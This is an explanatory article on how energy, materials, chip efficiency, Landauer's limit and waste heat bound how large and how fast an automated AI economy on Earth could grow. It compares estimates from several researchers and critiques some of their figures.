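# How physical and economic limits bound the reach of advanced AI on Earth

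## What it means for AI to be limited by physics and economics

The physical and economic limits of artificial intelligence (AI) are the constraints that energy, materials, manufacturing and time place on what AI systems can produce, however capable they become. Data centres need electricity, their chips come from factories that take years to build, and robots are built from metals that have to be mined. The central question is how large an AI economy could become on Earth, and how soon, if AI could do all the work that people do now. The answer matters for military power as well as living standards, because a country whose industry doubled every year would soon produce more weapons and goods than its rivals.

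"Large" here refers to physical output, such as tonnes of steel, numbers of machines and watts of electricity. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy, adds up goods at their market prices. Binder (2026) avoids GDP in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, arguing that prices would collapse if machines made everything, including more machines.

The question covers the period from now until people or machines begin to settle or mine other bodies in space. Equipment in Earth orbit counts as part of the Earth's economy because its materials come from Earth, but a mine on the Moon does not. This boundary greatly affects the answer because solar farms in space could capture over a billion times as much energy as solar farms on Earth, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought.

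### Full automation

Calculations of how fast such an economy could grow usually assume full automation, meaning that machines can do every mental and physical task in production at no higher cost than human labour. A robot that welds as well as a welder but costs ten times the welder's wage would change very little. The assumption covers the whole chain of production, from the mine and the power station to the repair crew, but it does not require machines to take over every job. Binder allows that people may still want human babysitters and singers, but steel can be made without them.

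The assumption of full automation matters so much because labour is the one input that today's economy cannot manufacture. A firm can buy a second set of machines, but without a second set of workers the machines stand idle. Binder uses this to explain why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If machines could do the work, the economy could manufacture its own labour and put far more of its output into growth. Someone who doubts that full automation will arrive can still accept this reasoning about its effects.

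### Four kinds of limit

An imaginary factory in a desert makes solar panels and, each year, all the machines, robots and building parts for one more factory like itself. No real factory could do this alone. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), think it more plausible that a network of plants, each making parts for the others' machines, could replicate as a group. The single factory stands in for that network to keep the arithmetic simple. One factory becomes two after a year, four after two and 1,024 after ten.

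Suppose the desert has room for 1,000 of them. That number is a ceiling, the largest size a quantity can reach however long it grows. When growth is fast, a higher ceiling delays the end of growth only a little. A desert twice the size would fill up only one year later, because each doubling adds about as much as all the earlier ones together.

The growth rate does affect the timing, and it depends on how long each factory takes to make another. If copying took two years instead of one, the desert would fill in twenty years rather than ten. Extra land would not speed this up, but better technology would. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles, so any limit on the growth rate holds only for a given set of production methods.

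The first factory also has to be built. If engineers need four years to develop the robots and build the first plant with ordinary machines and hired workers, the desert fills in year fourteen. This delay happens only once, so it postpones growth without changing its later speed. Construction lag, the time between committing materials to a factory and getting output from it, recurs with every copy and therefore lowers the growth rate itself.

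Now suppose each new factory needs a tonne of silver for the contacts on its panels, and the mines supply fifty tonnes a year. For six years the number of factories keeps doubling. In the seventh, the 64 existing factories could build 64 more but have silver for only fifty, so the doubling stops. From then on the desert gains fifty factories a year and takes about twenty-five years to fill. Silver has become a bottleneck, an input or task so hard to expand or replace that it holds back everything that depends on it. How long it remains one depends on how quickly engineers can open more mines, use less silver in each panel or switch to copper.

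A task that only people can do can also be a bottleneck. Binder considers an economy in which people must still do one task in 20. As machines take over the other 19, the workers who did them can all move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. The 20-fold figure is arithmetic, but it assumes that the displaced workers can learn the remaining task. Binder adds that someone will probably have automated that task by then, which is a guess about technology.

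### Energy, power and doubling time

Electricity can limit growth in any of these ways, but it is easy to misjudge those limits by confusing energy with power. Energy is an amount, measured in joules, and power is the rate at which something uses or supplies energy, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or about 8.6 million joules a day.

The distinction between energy and power matters for the desert factory because making a solar panel takes a certain amount of energy, while the finished panel supplies power. If a panel took 3.2 billion joules to make and delivers 100 watts on average, it needs 32 million seconds, or about a year, to produce as much energy as was used to make it. Engineers call this the energy payback time. It roughly limits how fast a solar industry could grow if it powered its own expansion.

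Figures for whole countries or the world come in gigawatts (billions of watts) and terawatts (trillions of watts). Davidson and Hadshar put the sunlight that hits the Earth at 200,000 terawatts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts human energy use at roughly 0.01% of that, which is about 20 terawatts. Sunlight therefore exceeds human energy use by a factor of roughly 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). An economy could not necessarily use all of that sunlight, because nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as waste heat, and the planet can shed only so much heat without warming.

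The time needed to cross a gap of that size depends on the doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double. The doubling time equals 0.69 (the natural logarithm of two) divided by the continuous growth rate, which is the rate when growth compounds from moment to moment instead of once a year. An economy that is 100% larger at the end of each year has a continuous growth rate of 0.69 and doubles in one year. An economy that is 3% larger at the end of each year has a continuous growth rate of just under 0.03.

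| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow 10-fold | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 78 years | 312 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years | 35 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 3.3 years | 13 years |

The world economy has grown at around 3% a year in recent decades. Economists who write about AI commonly use 30% a year as the threshold for explosive economic growth. If human energy use grew at 3% a year, it would take three centuries to match the sunlight that reaches the Earth, compared with thirteen years at 100%. People who disagree about the growth rate therefore also disagree about how soon physical limits would constrain growth.

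### The intelligence explosion and the industrial explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The term now means rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the feedback loops that could cause this by how long one cycle of each takes. AI systems could write better AI software, where the main delay is the roughly three months needed to train a new model. They could design better chips, but chip factories would need many months to adopt the designs and produce them in quantity. With robots, they could also build more chip factories, which would take years.

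An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical output caused by automated factories building more automated factories. The desert factory is a small version of this. An industrial explosion overlaps with AI self-improvement where robots build chip factories, and each could speed up the other, since more industry means more electricity and chips for AI. They are still separate processes, because AI software could improve enormously without new factories, and Binder's estimate of industrial growth assumes no self-improving AI and no new technology beyond what automation requires.

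Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later, because mental work is easier to automate than physical work. AI research involves less varied tasks than the physical economy does. Office work also produces documents, meeting notes and screen recordings that an AI system can learn from, while data on how people handle objects is expensive to collect. Tasks done entirely on a computer also avoid many of the practical obstacles of working in the physical world.

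They also expect it to run more slowly, at least at first, for two reasons. The first is that the underlying technology improves more slowly. The computation that a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, whereas they guess that robot technology takes between one and four years to double in efficiency. That range includes the figure for computation, so this reason is weak on its own. The second reason is stronger. Once a developer has trained a powerful AI system, it can run millions of copies almost at once, but after building the first perfect humanoid robot, manufacturers would need years to make millions more. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train.

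It is less clear how long the gap between the two would last. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since it would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which suggests that machinery has long been good enough for skilled work when its controller is competent. If so, the shortage of training data that Davidson and Hadshar describe might not hold robots back for long, though the robots would still have to be built.

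In late 2026, the automation of mental work was well ahead of the automation of factories. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete unaided rose from 23% to 46%, according to the company's *Research acceleration*, although people remained central to the work. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it had not yet reached AI that designs its own successor without human help. Shipments of humanoid robots in China were expected to reach 62,500 in 2026, up from about 18,000 the year before, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, but in factories the robots mostly loaded, carried and sorted. At one maker of wheel bearings, a robot took 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that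 a skilled worker could load in about 15. Samsung plans to make its factories fully or almost fully automatic by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), which also found that most humanoids in factories were still on trial and needed people. Even a plant without workers would not be fully automated as long as people mined its metals, built its machines and repaired the grid that powered it.

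Researchers who assume full automation tend to expect physical output to double in about a year, or in less than a year once technology improves. Most economists who have estimated AI's effect expect it to add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. One widely cited analysis by a Nobel laureate, which Binder mentions, estimated that AI would add a total of about 1% to US GDP over a decade.

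## How much computation the Earth could support

If machines did all the mental work in an economy, how much they could do would depend on how much computation they could perform. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Multiplying the machines' total power by their chips' energy efficiency, in FLOP per joule, gives the FLOP they perform each second. The maximum computation therefore depends on how much power machines could draw and how efficient chips could become. The numbers are easiest to read as powers of ten, where 10¹³ is a 1 followed by 13 zeros, or ten trillion.

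### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always uses energy. A bit in a computer's memory is either 0 or 1. Resetting it to 0, whatever it was before, halves the number of states the memory could be in, which lowers its entropy (roughly, its disorder). By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the computer and its surroundings cannot fall, so the computer has to give off enough heat to offset the decrease.

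The minimum heat per erased bit is kT ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Most experts accept the principle, according to Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

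Colder chips would not escape the limit, because a refrigerator has to pump their heat out into warmer surroundings, and this takes at least as much energy as the cold saves. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) uses this argument to dismiss hardware that runs at 0.015 kelvin as a way around the limit on Earth.

Converting a limit on erased bits into a limit on arithmetic requires knowing how many bits each FLOP erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, consider 8-bit numbers, which are precise enough for much AI work. Each operation turns two such numbers into one, so it erases at least eight of the 16 input bits. They round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They estimate that today's chips achieve about 10¹³, which leaves room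 for a three-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Ten erased bits is close to the logical minimum, but Carlsmith cites an estimate that the most efficient current designs for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erase 512. Using 512 instead of ten lowers the limit to about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule and the remaining improvement to about 60,000-fold. To get near ten, engineers would need circuits that undo their intermediate steps instead of erasing them.

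### Today's efficiency

The figure of 10¹³ FLOP per joule is about right for the best chips of 2026 at peak performance. The chip designer NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin processors at 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit FLOP per second, or 7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. The chip alone does slightly better. According to NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72*, a rack of 72 chips performs 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which is 1.75 × 10¹⁶ per chip. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts each chip's power at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, which gives between 7.6 × 10¹² and 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

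In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Large clusters achieve only about half their theoretical output, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI. Sharma also accounts for memory, networks and cooling, and estimates 10¹² FLOP per joule for real workloads, a tenth of the figure Davidson and colleagues use.

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has grown by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that pace, an improvement of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take about 44 years. Rubin has fallen behind this trend in 16-bit arithmetic. It performs around 2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, 25% to 60% better than the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip in 2023. Three years of growth at 40% would have made it 2.7 times as efficient. NVIDIA has concentrated on shorter numbers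 instead, and a Rubin chip performs almost nine times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Engineers cannot repeat that gain many times, because a 4-bit number has few bits left to remove.

### Why ordinary transistors may stop well short

At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a chip spends as much energy on one FLOP as it would take to erase 35 million bits at Landauer's limit. This is partly because a single FLOP involves switching many transistors. Each switch also uses between a thousand and a million times the minimum energy, according to *Photons = Tokens*.

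Nearly all of today's processors use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology, in which transistors represent bits as electric charge. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimated how energy-efficient CMOS processors could become by adding up the minimum energy needed by the transistors and the wires between them.

A transistor that held a bit with only kT ln 2 of energy would keep losing it to thermal noise, and reliable storage needs ten to a hundred times more. A single switch is estimated to use between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and a 4-bit FLOP is estimated to need between 30 and 3,000 switches. The low figure is for a bare multiplying circuit of about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any moment. The high figure includes the control circuits that a working chip needs.

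Sending data through wires often takes more energy than the arithmetic. To send a signal, a chip has to charge a wire, and the energy needed depends on the wire's length and the square of the voltage. Sending one bit across a modern chip takes about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), four times as much as a 16-bit FLOP, and fetching a bit from external memory takes about 5,000 femtojoules. Making wires thinner helps little, because the charge that a centimetre of wire holds at a given voltage has barely changed in 15 years. Lowering the voltage helps more. Transistors could in theory switch at 0.036 volts, compared with about 0.7 today, but the difference between on and off would then be so small that correcting the errors would probably take as much energy as the lower voltage saved. Ho and colleagues therefore used 0.1 volts as their lowest value.

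Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the best possible CMOS chip is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule. They assume that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, which implies about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP per joule. That is roughly a hundred times as efficient as today's chips, but less than a ten-thousandth of the limit that Davidson and colleagues derive from Landauer's principle. For 16-bit operations, the central estimate is 200 times the efficiency of the H100, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

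Ho and colleagues calculate that, with a 200-fold gain, a training run using as much energy as the world uses in a year could perform about 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly ten billion times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Their limit applies only to one way of building chips, CMOS, and leaves out carbon nanotubes, optical connections, analogue circuits and designs that compute inside the memory, any of which might do better. No one has shown that these could replace CMOS at scale, so a gain of about two orders of magnitude has much better support than a gain of six.

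### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to bits that a computer erases, and in principle a computer need not erase many. If it adds 5 and 7 and keeps only the 12, the original numbers are lost, but if it also keeps the 5, it can work out the 7 and has erased nothing. Engineers call this reversible computing. A long calculation would fill the memory with leftover numbers, but the computer can copy the final answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state without erasing anything. Carlsmith reports that the extra time and memory this requires are fairly modest.

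Reversible hardware is much harder to build. A CMOS chip discharges its transistors quickly and loses most of their stored energy as heat. A reversible chip would have to recover that energy by moving charge slowly and precisely. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, said the engineering required would make today's best devices look as crude as carving on stone tablets. He regards the trade-off between speed and wasted energy as the main obstacle, though he knows of no fundamental law that rules out improving it.

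To beat the limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, a reversible chip would have to waste less energy on each FLOP than the heat released by erasing ten bits, which is about three million times less than a Rubin chip uses. Avoiding erasure brings little benefit until other losses shrink. Jess Riedel, a physicist whom Carlsmith interviewed, argued that it is not worthwhile while ordinary chips waste thousands of times kT on every operation. Reversible chips could become attractive in an economy with plenty of chips and little spare power, where their slowness would matter less than wasted energy.

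### How much power AI could use

Davidson and colleagues separately estimate how far chip production could grow before it ran out of energy on Earth. They estimate that AI uses 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and suppose that this share could rise 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%. They also suppose that solar power could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplied together, these increases give a factor of 300,000, which they report as about five orders of magnitude.

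Their starting share is already out of date. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). World electricity use averages about three terawatts, so this was roughly 0.3%, the top of their range. The share has probably risen since, because the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, much faster than their efficiency improves. This growth brings AI closer to the ceiling without changing it.

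The final share of 10% to 30% is a guess, but even if computing took all the electricity, it would use only three to ten times as much. Sharma uses 1% to 10% of all energy as a realistic range, since people also need energy for food, factories and transport.

The 3,000-fold increase in solar power looks too high. It would raise today's energy use of 20 terawatts to 60,000, or about as much sunlight as falls on all the world's land. Commercial panels turn only a fifth to a quarter of sunlight into electricity, so covering all the land with them would supply 600 to 700 times today's energy use, and less after accounting for clouds. Using 600 instead of 3,000 lowers the total factor from 300,000 to 60,000. That is still close to five orders of magnitude, so the rounded estimate still holds as a limit set by sunlight, though waste heat could restrict total power much further.

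### How many brains' worth

With 1,000 terawatts (10¹⁵ joules per second) for computing, machines could perform 10²⁸ FLOP per second at 10¹³ FLOP per joule. One thousand terawatts is 50 times as much power as people now use for everything, and is at the low end of the 1,000 to 3,000 terawatts that the estimate by Davidson and colleagues implies for AI. Using that much power would take about 400 billion Rubin chips.

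Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software. At that rate, 10²⁸ FLOP per second is 10¹³ brains' worth of computation, or more than 1,000 for each person alive. Each brain's worth would draw 100 watts, about as much as a human body.

Carlsmith's figure is very uncertain. His main method was to estimate how many times a second signals cross the connections between neurons, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, and multiply that by one to 100 FLOP per crossing. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The table shows how many brains' worth of computation 1,000 terawatts would support across that range.

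| Chip efficiency (8-bit FLOP per joule) | Total FLOP per second | If a brain needs 10¹³ FLOP per second | If a brain needs 10¹⁵ | If a brain needs 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's peak: 10¹³ | 10²⁸ | 10¹⁵ brains | 10¹³ brains | 10¹¹ brains |
| Best CMOS: about 10¹⁵ | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁷ brains | 10¹⁵ brains | 10¹³ brains |
| Landauer's limit: 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10²¹ brains | 3 × 10¹⁹ brains | 3 × 10¹⁷ brains |

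At today's efficiency, the Earth could support computation equal to between about 12 and more than 100,000 human brains for each living person. Uncertainty about how much computation a brain performs therefore matters more than whether CMOS chips can become a hundred times more efficient.

The brain could also need more than this range allows. Carlsmith looked for an upper bound using Landauer's limit, which implies that a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Several experts he consulted thought that matching the brain would take fewer FLOP per second than that, and he gave a probability of less than 10% that it would take more than 10²¹. If it took 10²¹, 1,000 terawatts at today's efficiency would support the equivalent of only ten million brains, far fewer than the number of people alive.

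Sharma does a similar calculation with more cautious inputs of 10¹² FLOP per joule and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for a brain. On those figures, all the energy people use today could support about two billion brains' worth of computation. Data centres use about 0.24% of that energy, and much of their work is unrelated to AI. AI today is therefore far below even the limit set by today's energy supply.

### What more computation would buy

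Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation covers only arithmetic. To work as a mind, a computer would also need enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its processors busy, as well as suitable software, which might be very hard to write.

Better software could also do the same work with fewer FLOP. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) collects evidence that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by a factor of three to six each year. The computation needed to run a trained model has fallen about threefold each year. If software could do a brain's work with a thousandth of the arithmetic, every brain count in the table would rise a thousandfold without any new chips or power stations.

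Davidson and colleagues guess that training could become about 13 orders of magnitude more efficient, which is more than they expect from chip efficiency and chip production combined. They suppose that a highly capable AI will take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, five orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10²⁴ a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning. They add another four to 12 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because evolution had to build brains out of living cells. The total is nine to 17, and 13 is the midpoint. Carlsmith's uncertainty also affects this estimate. If the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second instead of 10¹⁵, the gap between AI training and a lifetime of human learning shrinks from five orders of magnitude to three.

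Capability may grow much more slowly than computation. Forethought estimates that chips could improve by up to six orders of magnitude. If past trends continued, that full improvement would produce only about two jumps in capability as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability will keep pace with computation or whether each equal gain in capability will need many times more computation than the last.

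Greater intelligence would not bring a proportionate increase in power over the physical world either. Genewein and colleagues caution that even AI far beyond the human level might not cure ageing or restore the climate. A mining company with a thousand times as many planners might choose better sites and waste less ore, but it would still need excavators, and the factories that make them would compete with the computers for electricity.

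## How much energy can be used on Earth before heat becomes the limit

Human energy use is about 20 terawatts, or 6.33 × 10²⁰ joules a year. It could double about 13 times before it matched the roughly 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reaching the Earth, but waste heat sets a much lower limit. If the extra energy came from nuclear fusion or other fuels, six doublings would eventually warm the planet by about two degrees, and eight doublings by about eight degrees.

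### How long growth takes to reach a limit

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates the time that growing energy use takes to reach any limit as t = k/r, where r is the continuous growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to today's use. Sunlight is about 8,600 times today's energy use, so k is 9.1 if sunlight is the limit. Energy use would reach that limit in three centuries at 3% growth and in 13 years if it doubled every year, as before, and in about 60 years at 15% growth.

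A higher limit would take only a little longer to reach, because the time needed grows with the logarithm of the limit. A limit ten times higher adds only 2.3 to k, or 15 years at 15% growth.

Nachtrieb and Smith's headline results assume that all energy use grows at 15% a year, the recent growth rate of data centres' demand for power. Data centres drew only about 55 gigawatts on average in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency figure in Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*. At 15% annual growth, data centres alone would take about 100 years to use as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. Nachtrieb and Smith also simulate AI's demand growing at 15% and all other demand at 2%, in which case solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100. A fully automated economy's energy use would depend mainly on how fast factories could build more factories,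 which neither version models.

### Which energy sources add heat

The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it gets warmer. A new source of heat therefore warms the planet until the extra radiation equals the added heat.

Using coal, gas, uranium or fusion fuel adds new heat, because it releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Fusion does this even though it emits no carbon dioxide. Fuel would not be the constraint on fusion. Its main fuel is deuterium, and the amount that Nachtrieb and Smith estimate is in seawater would cover today's energy use for 25 billion years.

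Solar power usually adds less heat to the planet than nuclear power does, because most of the sunlight that hits a panel would have heated the ground anyway. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) shows that panels add heat only where they reflect less sunlight than the surface they cover. Suppose that desert sand reflects 30% of the sunlight, while a panel reflects 10% and turns 22% into electricity, which becomes heat when it is used. Out of every 100 joules of sunlight, the sand would absorb 70 and the panel absorbs 90, so the panel adds 20 joules of heat for 22 joules of electricity. On dark ground that also reflects 10%, it adds none. A nuclear power station, which turns about a third of its heat into electricity, would release about 66 joules of new heat to supply the same 22.

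### How much new heat the planet could take

Nachtrieb and Smith define their heat limit as the point where waste heat raises the Earth's surface to 100 °C. They calculate that reaching it would take about 22,000 times today's energy use, or 440,000 terawatts. That is more than twice the sunlight reaching the Earth, so only fusion or another non-solar source could supply it.

The calculation starts from too low a temperature. A k of 10 implies that the Earth begins at about 255 kelvin (−18 °C), its temperature without a greenhouse effect. The surface actually averages about 288 kelvin (15 °C). Starting from 288 halves the energy needed to reach boiling point, but at 15% growth it shortens the time only from 67 years to 62.

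Using the boiling point of water as the limit is a much bigger problem. As *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) points out, people would be unable to live on Earth long before its surface reached 100 °C. Balbi and Lingam collect several lower thresholds from other research. Rapid warming of about six degrees might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and warming of 12 degrees could make large parts of the world uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At an average surface temperature of around 57 °C, the planet could start losing its water to space.

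A more practical limit is 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that arrives, or 121,000 terawatts, so the limit is about 1,200 terawatts. That is 60 times today's energy use, which would reach it after six doublings.

The Earth sheds heat by radiating it to space, and this radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. To shed 1% more heat, the Earth therefore has to become about a quarter of a per cent warmer, which is between 0.6 and 0.7°C. The lower figure is based on the temperature at which the planet radiates to space, and the higher one on the temperature at its surface.

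Climate feedbacks would make the actual warming larger. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker land and sea. The warming so far gives a rough idea of their size:

- The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, on the figure Balbi and Lingam use.
- The Earth has warmed by about 1.2 degrees and still absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*.
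- The 1.2 degrees has therefore offset only about 1.3 watts per square metre, which works out at 0.9 degrees for each watt.

Spread over the whole Earth, 1,200 terawatts of new heat is 2.4 watts per square metre, which would cause about two degrees of warming. The usual estimate of about three degrees of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide gives a similar answer.

| Limit | Power (terawatts) | Multiple of today's use | Time at 3% a year | Time at 15% a year | Time at one doubling a year |
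|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New heat of 1% of absorbed sunlight (about 2 degrees) | 1,200 | 60 | 137 years | 27 years | 6 years |
| New heat of 4% of absorbed sunlight (about 8 degrees) | 4,900 | 240 | 183 years | 37 years | 8 years |
| All the sunlight reaching the Earth | 173,000 | 8,600 | 302 years | 60 years | 13 years |
| Boiling point, as Nachtrieb and Smith calculate it | 440,000 | 22,000 | 333 years | 67 years | 14 years |

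Two degrees is a judgement about acceptable damage, and it would come on top of greenhouse warming. A government that cared more about industrial output than the climate might accept more, but this would gain it little time, because each doubling of energy use also doubles the warming it causes. The eight-degree figure assumes that feedbacks stay in proportion, which is uncertain for such a large change.

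The oceans would delay the warming from waste heat. Given the heat capacity used in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, 1,200 terawatts of new heat would at first warm the planet by less than 0.1 degrees a year. An economy that doubled every year could complete its seventh and eighth doublings before most of the warming from its sixth had arrived. People could therefore use more power for a few years than waste heat would let them sustain for decades.

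Solar power could avoid part of this limit, depending on where the panels stood. Panels on a tenth of the world's land would generate about 1,000 terawatts if they all stood in the sunniest regions under cloudless skies. If they all covered bright sand, they would add about 900 terawatts of heat, or three-quarters of the 1% allowance. On darker ground they would add far less, though much of that ground is forest or farmland. Davidson and colleagues' estimate implies 1,000 to 3,000 terawatts for AI. It would be hard to supply that much from fusion without serious warming, but solar power might supply the lower end.

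### The claim of a 6.5-year countdown

Some recent work suggests the heat limit is much closer. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* argues that accumulating heat will cross critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years, and that unrestrained AI growth could shorten this to four or five years.

Warming the climate by one degree takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules. The world is about 0.3 degrees short of 1.5 degrees above pre-industrial temperatures, so it can absorb another 1.42 × 10²³ joules before reaching that level. The Earth gains 2.19 × 10²² joules a year more than it radiates, and at that rate it would reach 1.5 degrees in 6.5 years.

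Nearly all of this gain is solar heat that greenhouse gases keep from escaping. A follow-up paper, *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), puts the heat that human activity releases directly at 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, a thirty-sixth of the total. By itself, that heat would take about 240 years to use up the same room, and longer in practice because a warmer Earth radiates more. Zhu and Zhu accept that stopping all of it would barely change the overall trend.

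AI's share is far smaller, since all data centres together use 55 gigawatts, less than a ten-thousandth of the Earth's energy imbalance. To shorten the countdown to five years, AI would have to release an average of about 200 terawatts from now on, ten times as much as people use for everything. Shortening it to four years would take more than 400 terawatts.

The 6.5-year figure is a reasonable but crude forecast of when greenhouse warming will pass 1.5 degrees. It does not measure how close waste heat is to a limit. Passing 1.5 degrees would increase the risk of lasting damage, but it is not a known point of collapse. For now, AI warms the planet mainly through the carbon dioxide emitted by the power stations that supply it.

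### Whether the economy could grow without more energy

A limit on energy does not necessarily limit GDP, since people can pay for things that take little energy to make. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) estimates how large GDP could become. It fits a curve to data from 1960 to 2015, in which world GDP rose 2.8-fold with each doubling of energy production, and assumes that this relationship will hold for centuries.

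They also assumed that growth would stop at seven degrees of warming, a limit they chose because heat stress and other damage would be severe by then. If greenhouse gases caused two of those degrees, waste heat could cause the other five. With fusion or solar power from satellites, energy production could then grow about 400-fold and GDP about 7,000-fold. At 2% annual growth, GDP would reach that level in 447 years. If greenhouse gases instead caused five of the seven degrees, the ceiling on GDP would fall to about 1,800 times its 2017 level.

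Without new energy sources, Hein and Rudelle's ceilings are only 1.3 to 14 times the 2017 level. These low ceilings depend on an estimate that competition for land would limit renewable energy to between 23 and 114 terawatts. An automated economy might cover much more land with panels, so the ceilings depend on choices about land as much as on physics. The high ceilings are too generous because the warming formula leaves out most climate feedbacks. With feedbacks of the size estimated above, the waste heat that Hein and Rudelle expect to cause five degrees of warming would cause more than ten.

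Economists often respond to such limits by arguing that value can be "decoupled" from energy. A counsellor can get better at the job, or a painting can become more valuable, without anyone burning more fuel. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy reports that the energy used per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1% a year, but output has grown faster, so total energy use has kept rising.

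Murphy then supposes that physical production stops growing while the economy keeps expanding tenfold each century. If physical goods were half the economy at the start, they would be 5% of it after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would become almost free relative to people's incomes, even though everyone would still need them and nobody could produce more. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because one rich person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. Growth in value would therefore stop soon after physical growth did.

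Whether he is right depends on what people would want as they became richer. If they competed for more land, travel and machines, prices would rise as he expects. If they already had enough of these, they might spend the rest of their income on services, and the physical share of the economy could shrink a lot. Farming has already fallen to a few per cent or less of output in rich countries without anyone monopolizing the food supply, although food production kept growing.

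This dispute matters little for physical power. A country whose GDP doubled because its people valued its films more highly would have no more steel, ships or drones than before. Greater efficiency would let the same energy produce more goods, but many machines have little room left to improve. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. He expects much less than a tenfold improvement in most uses, and even a tenfold gain would add only a little over three doublings of output. Computing has more room to improve, because conventional chips could probably become about a hundred times as efficient.

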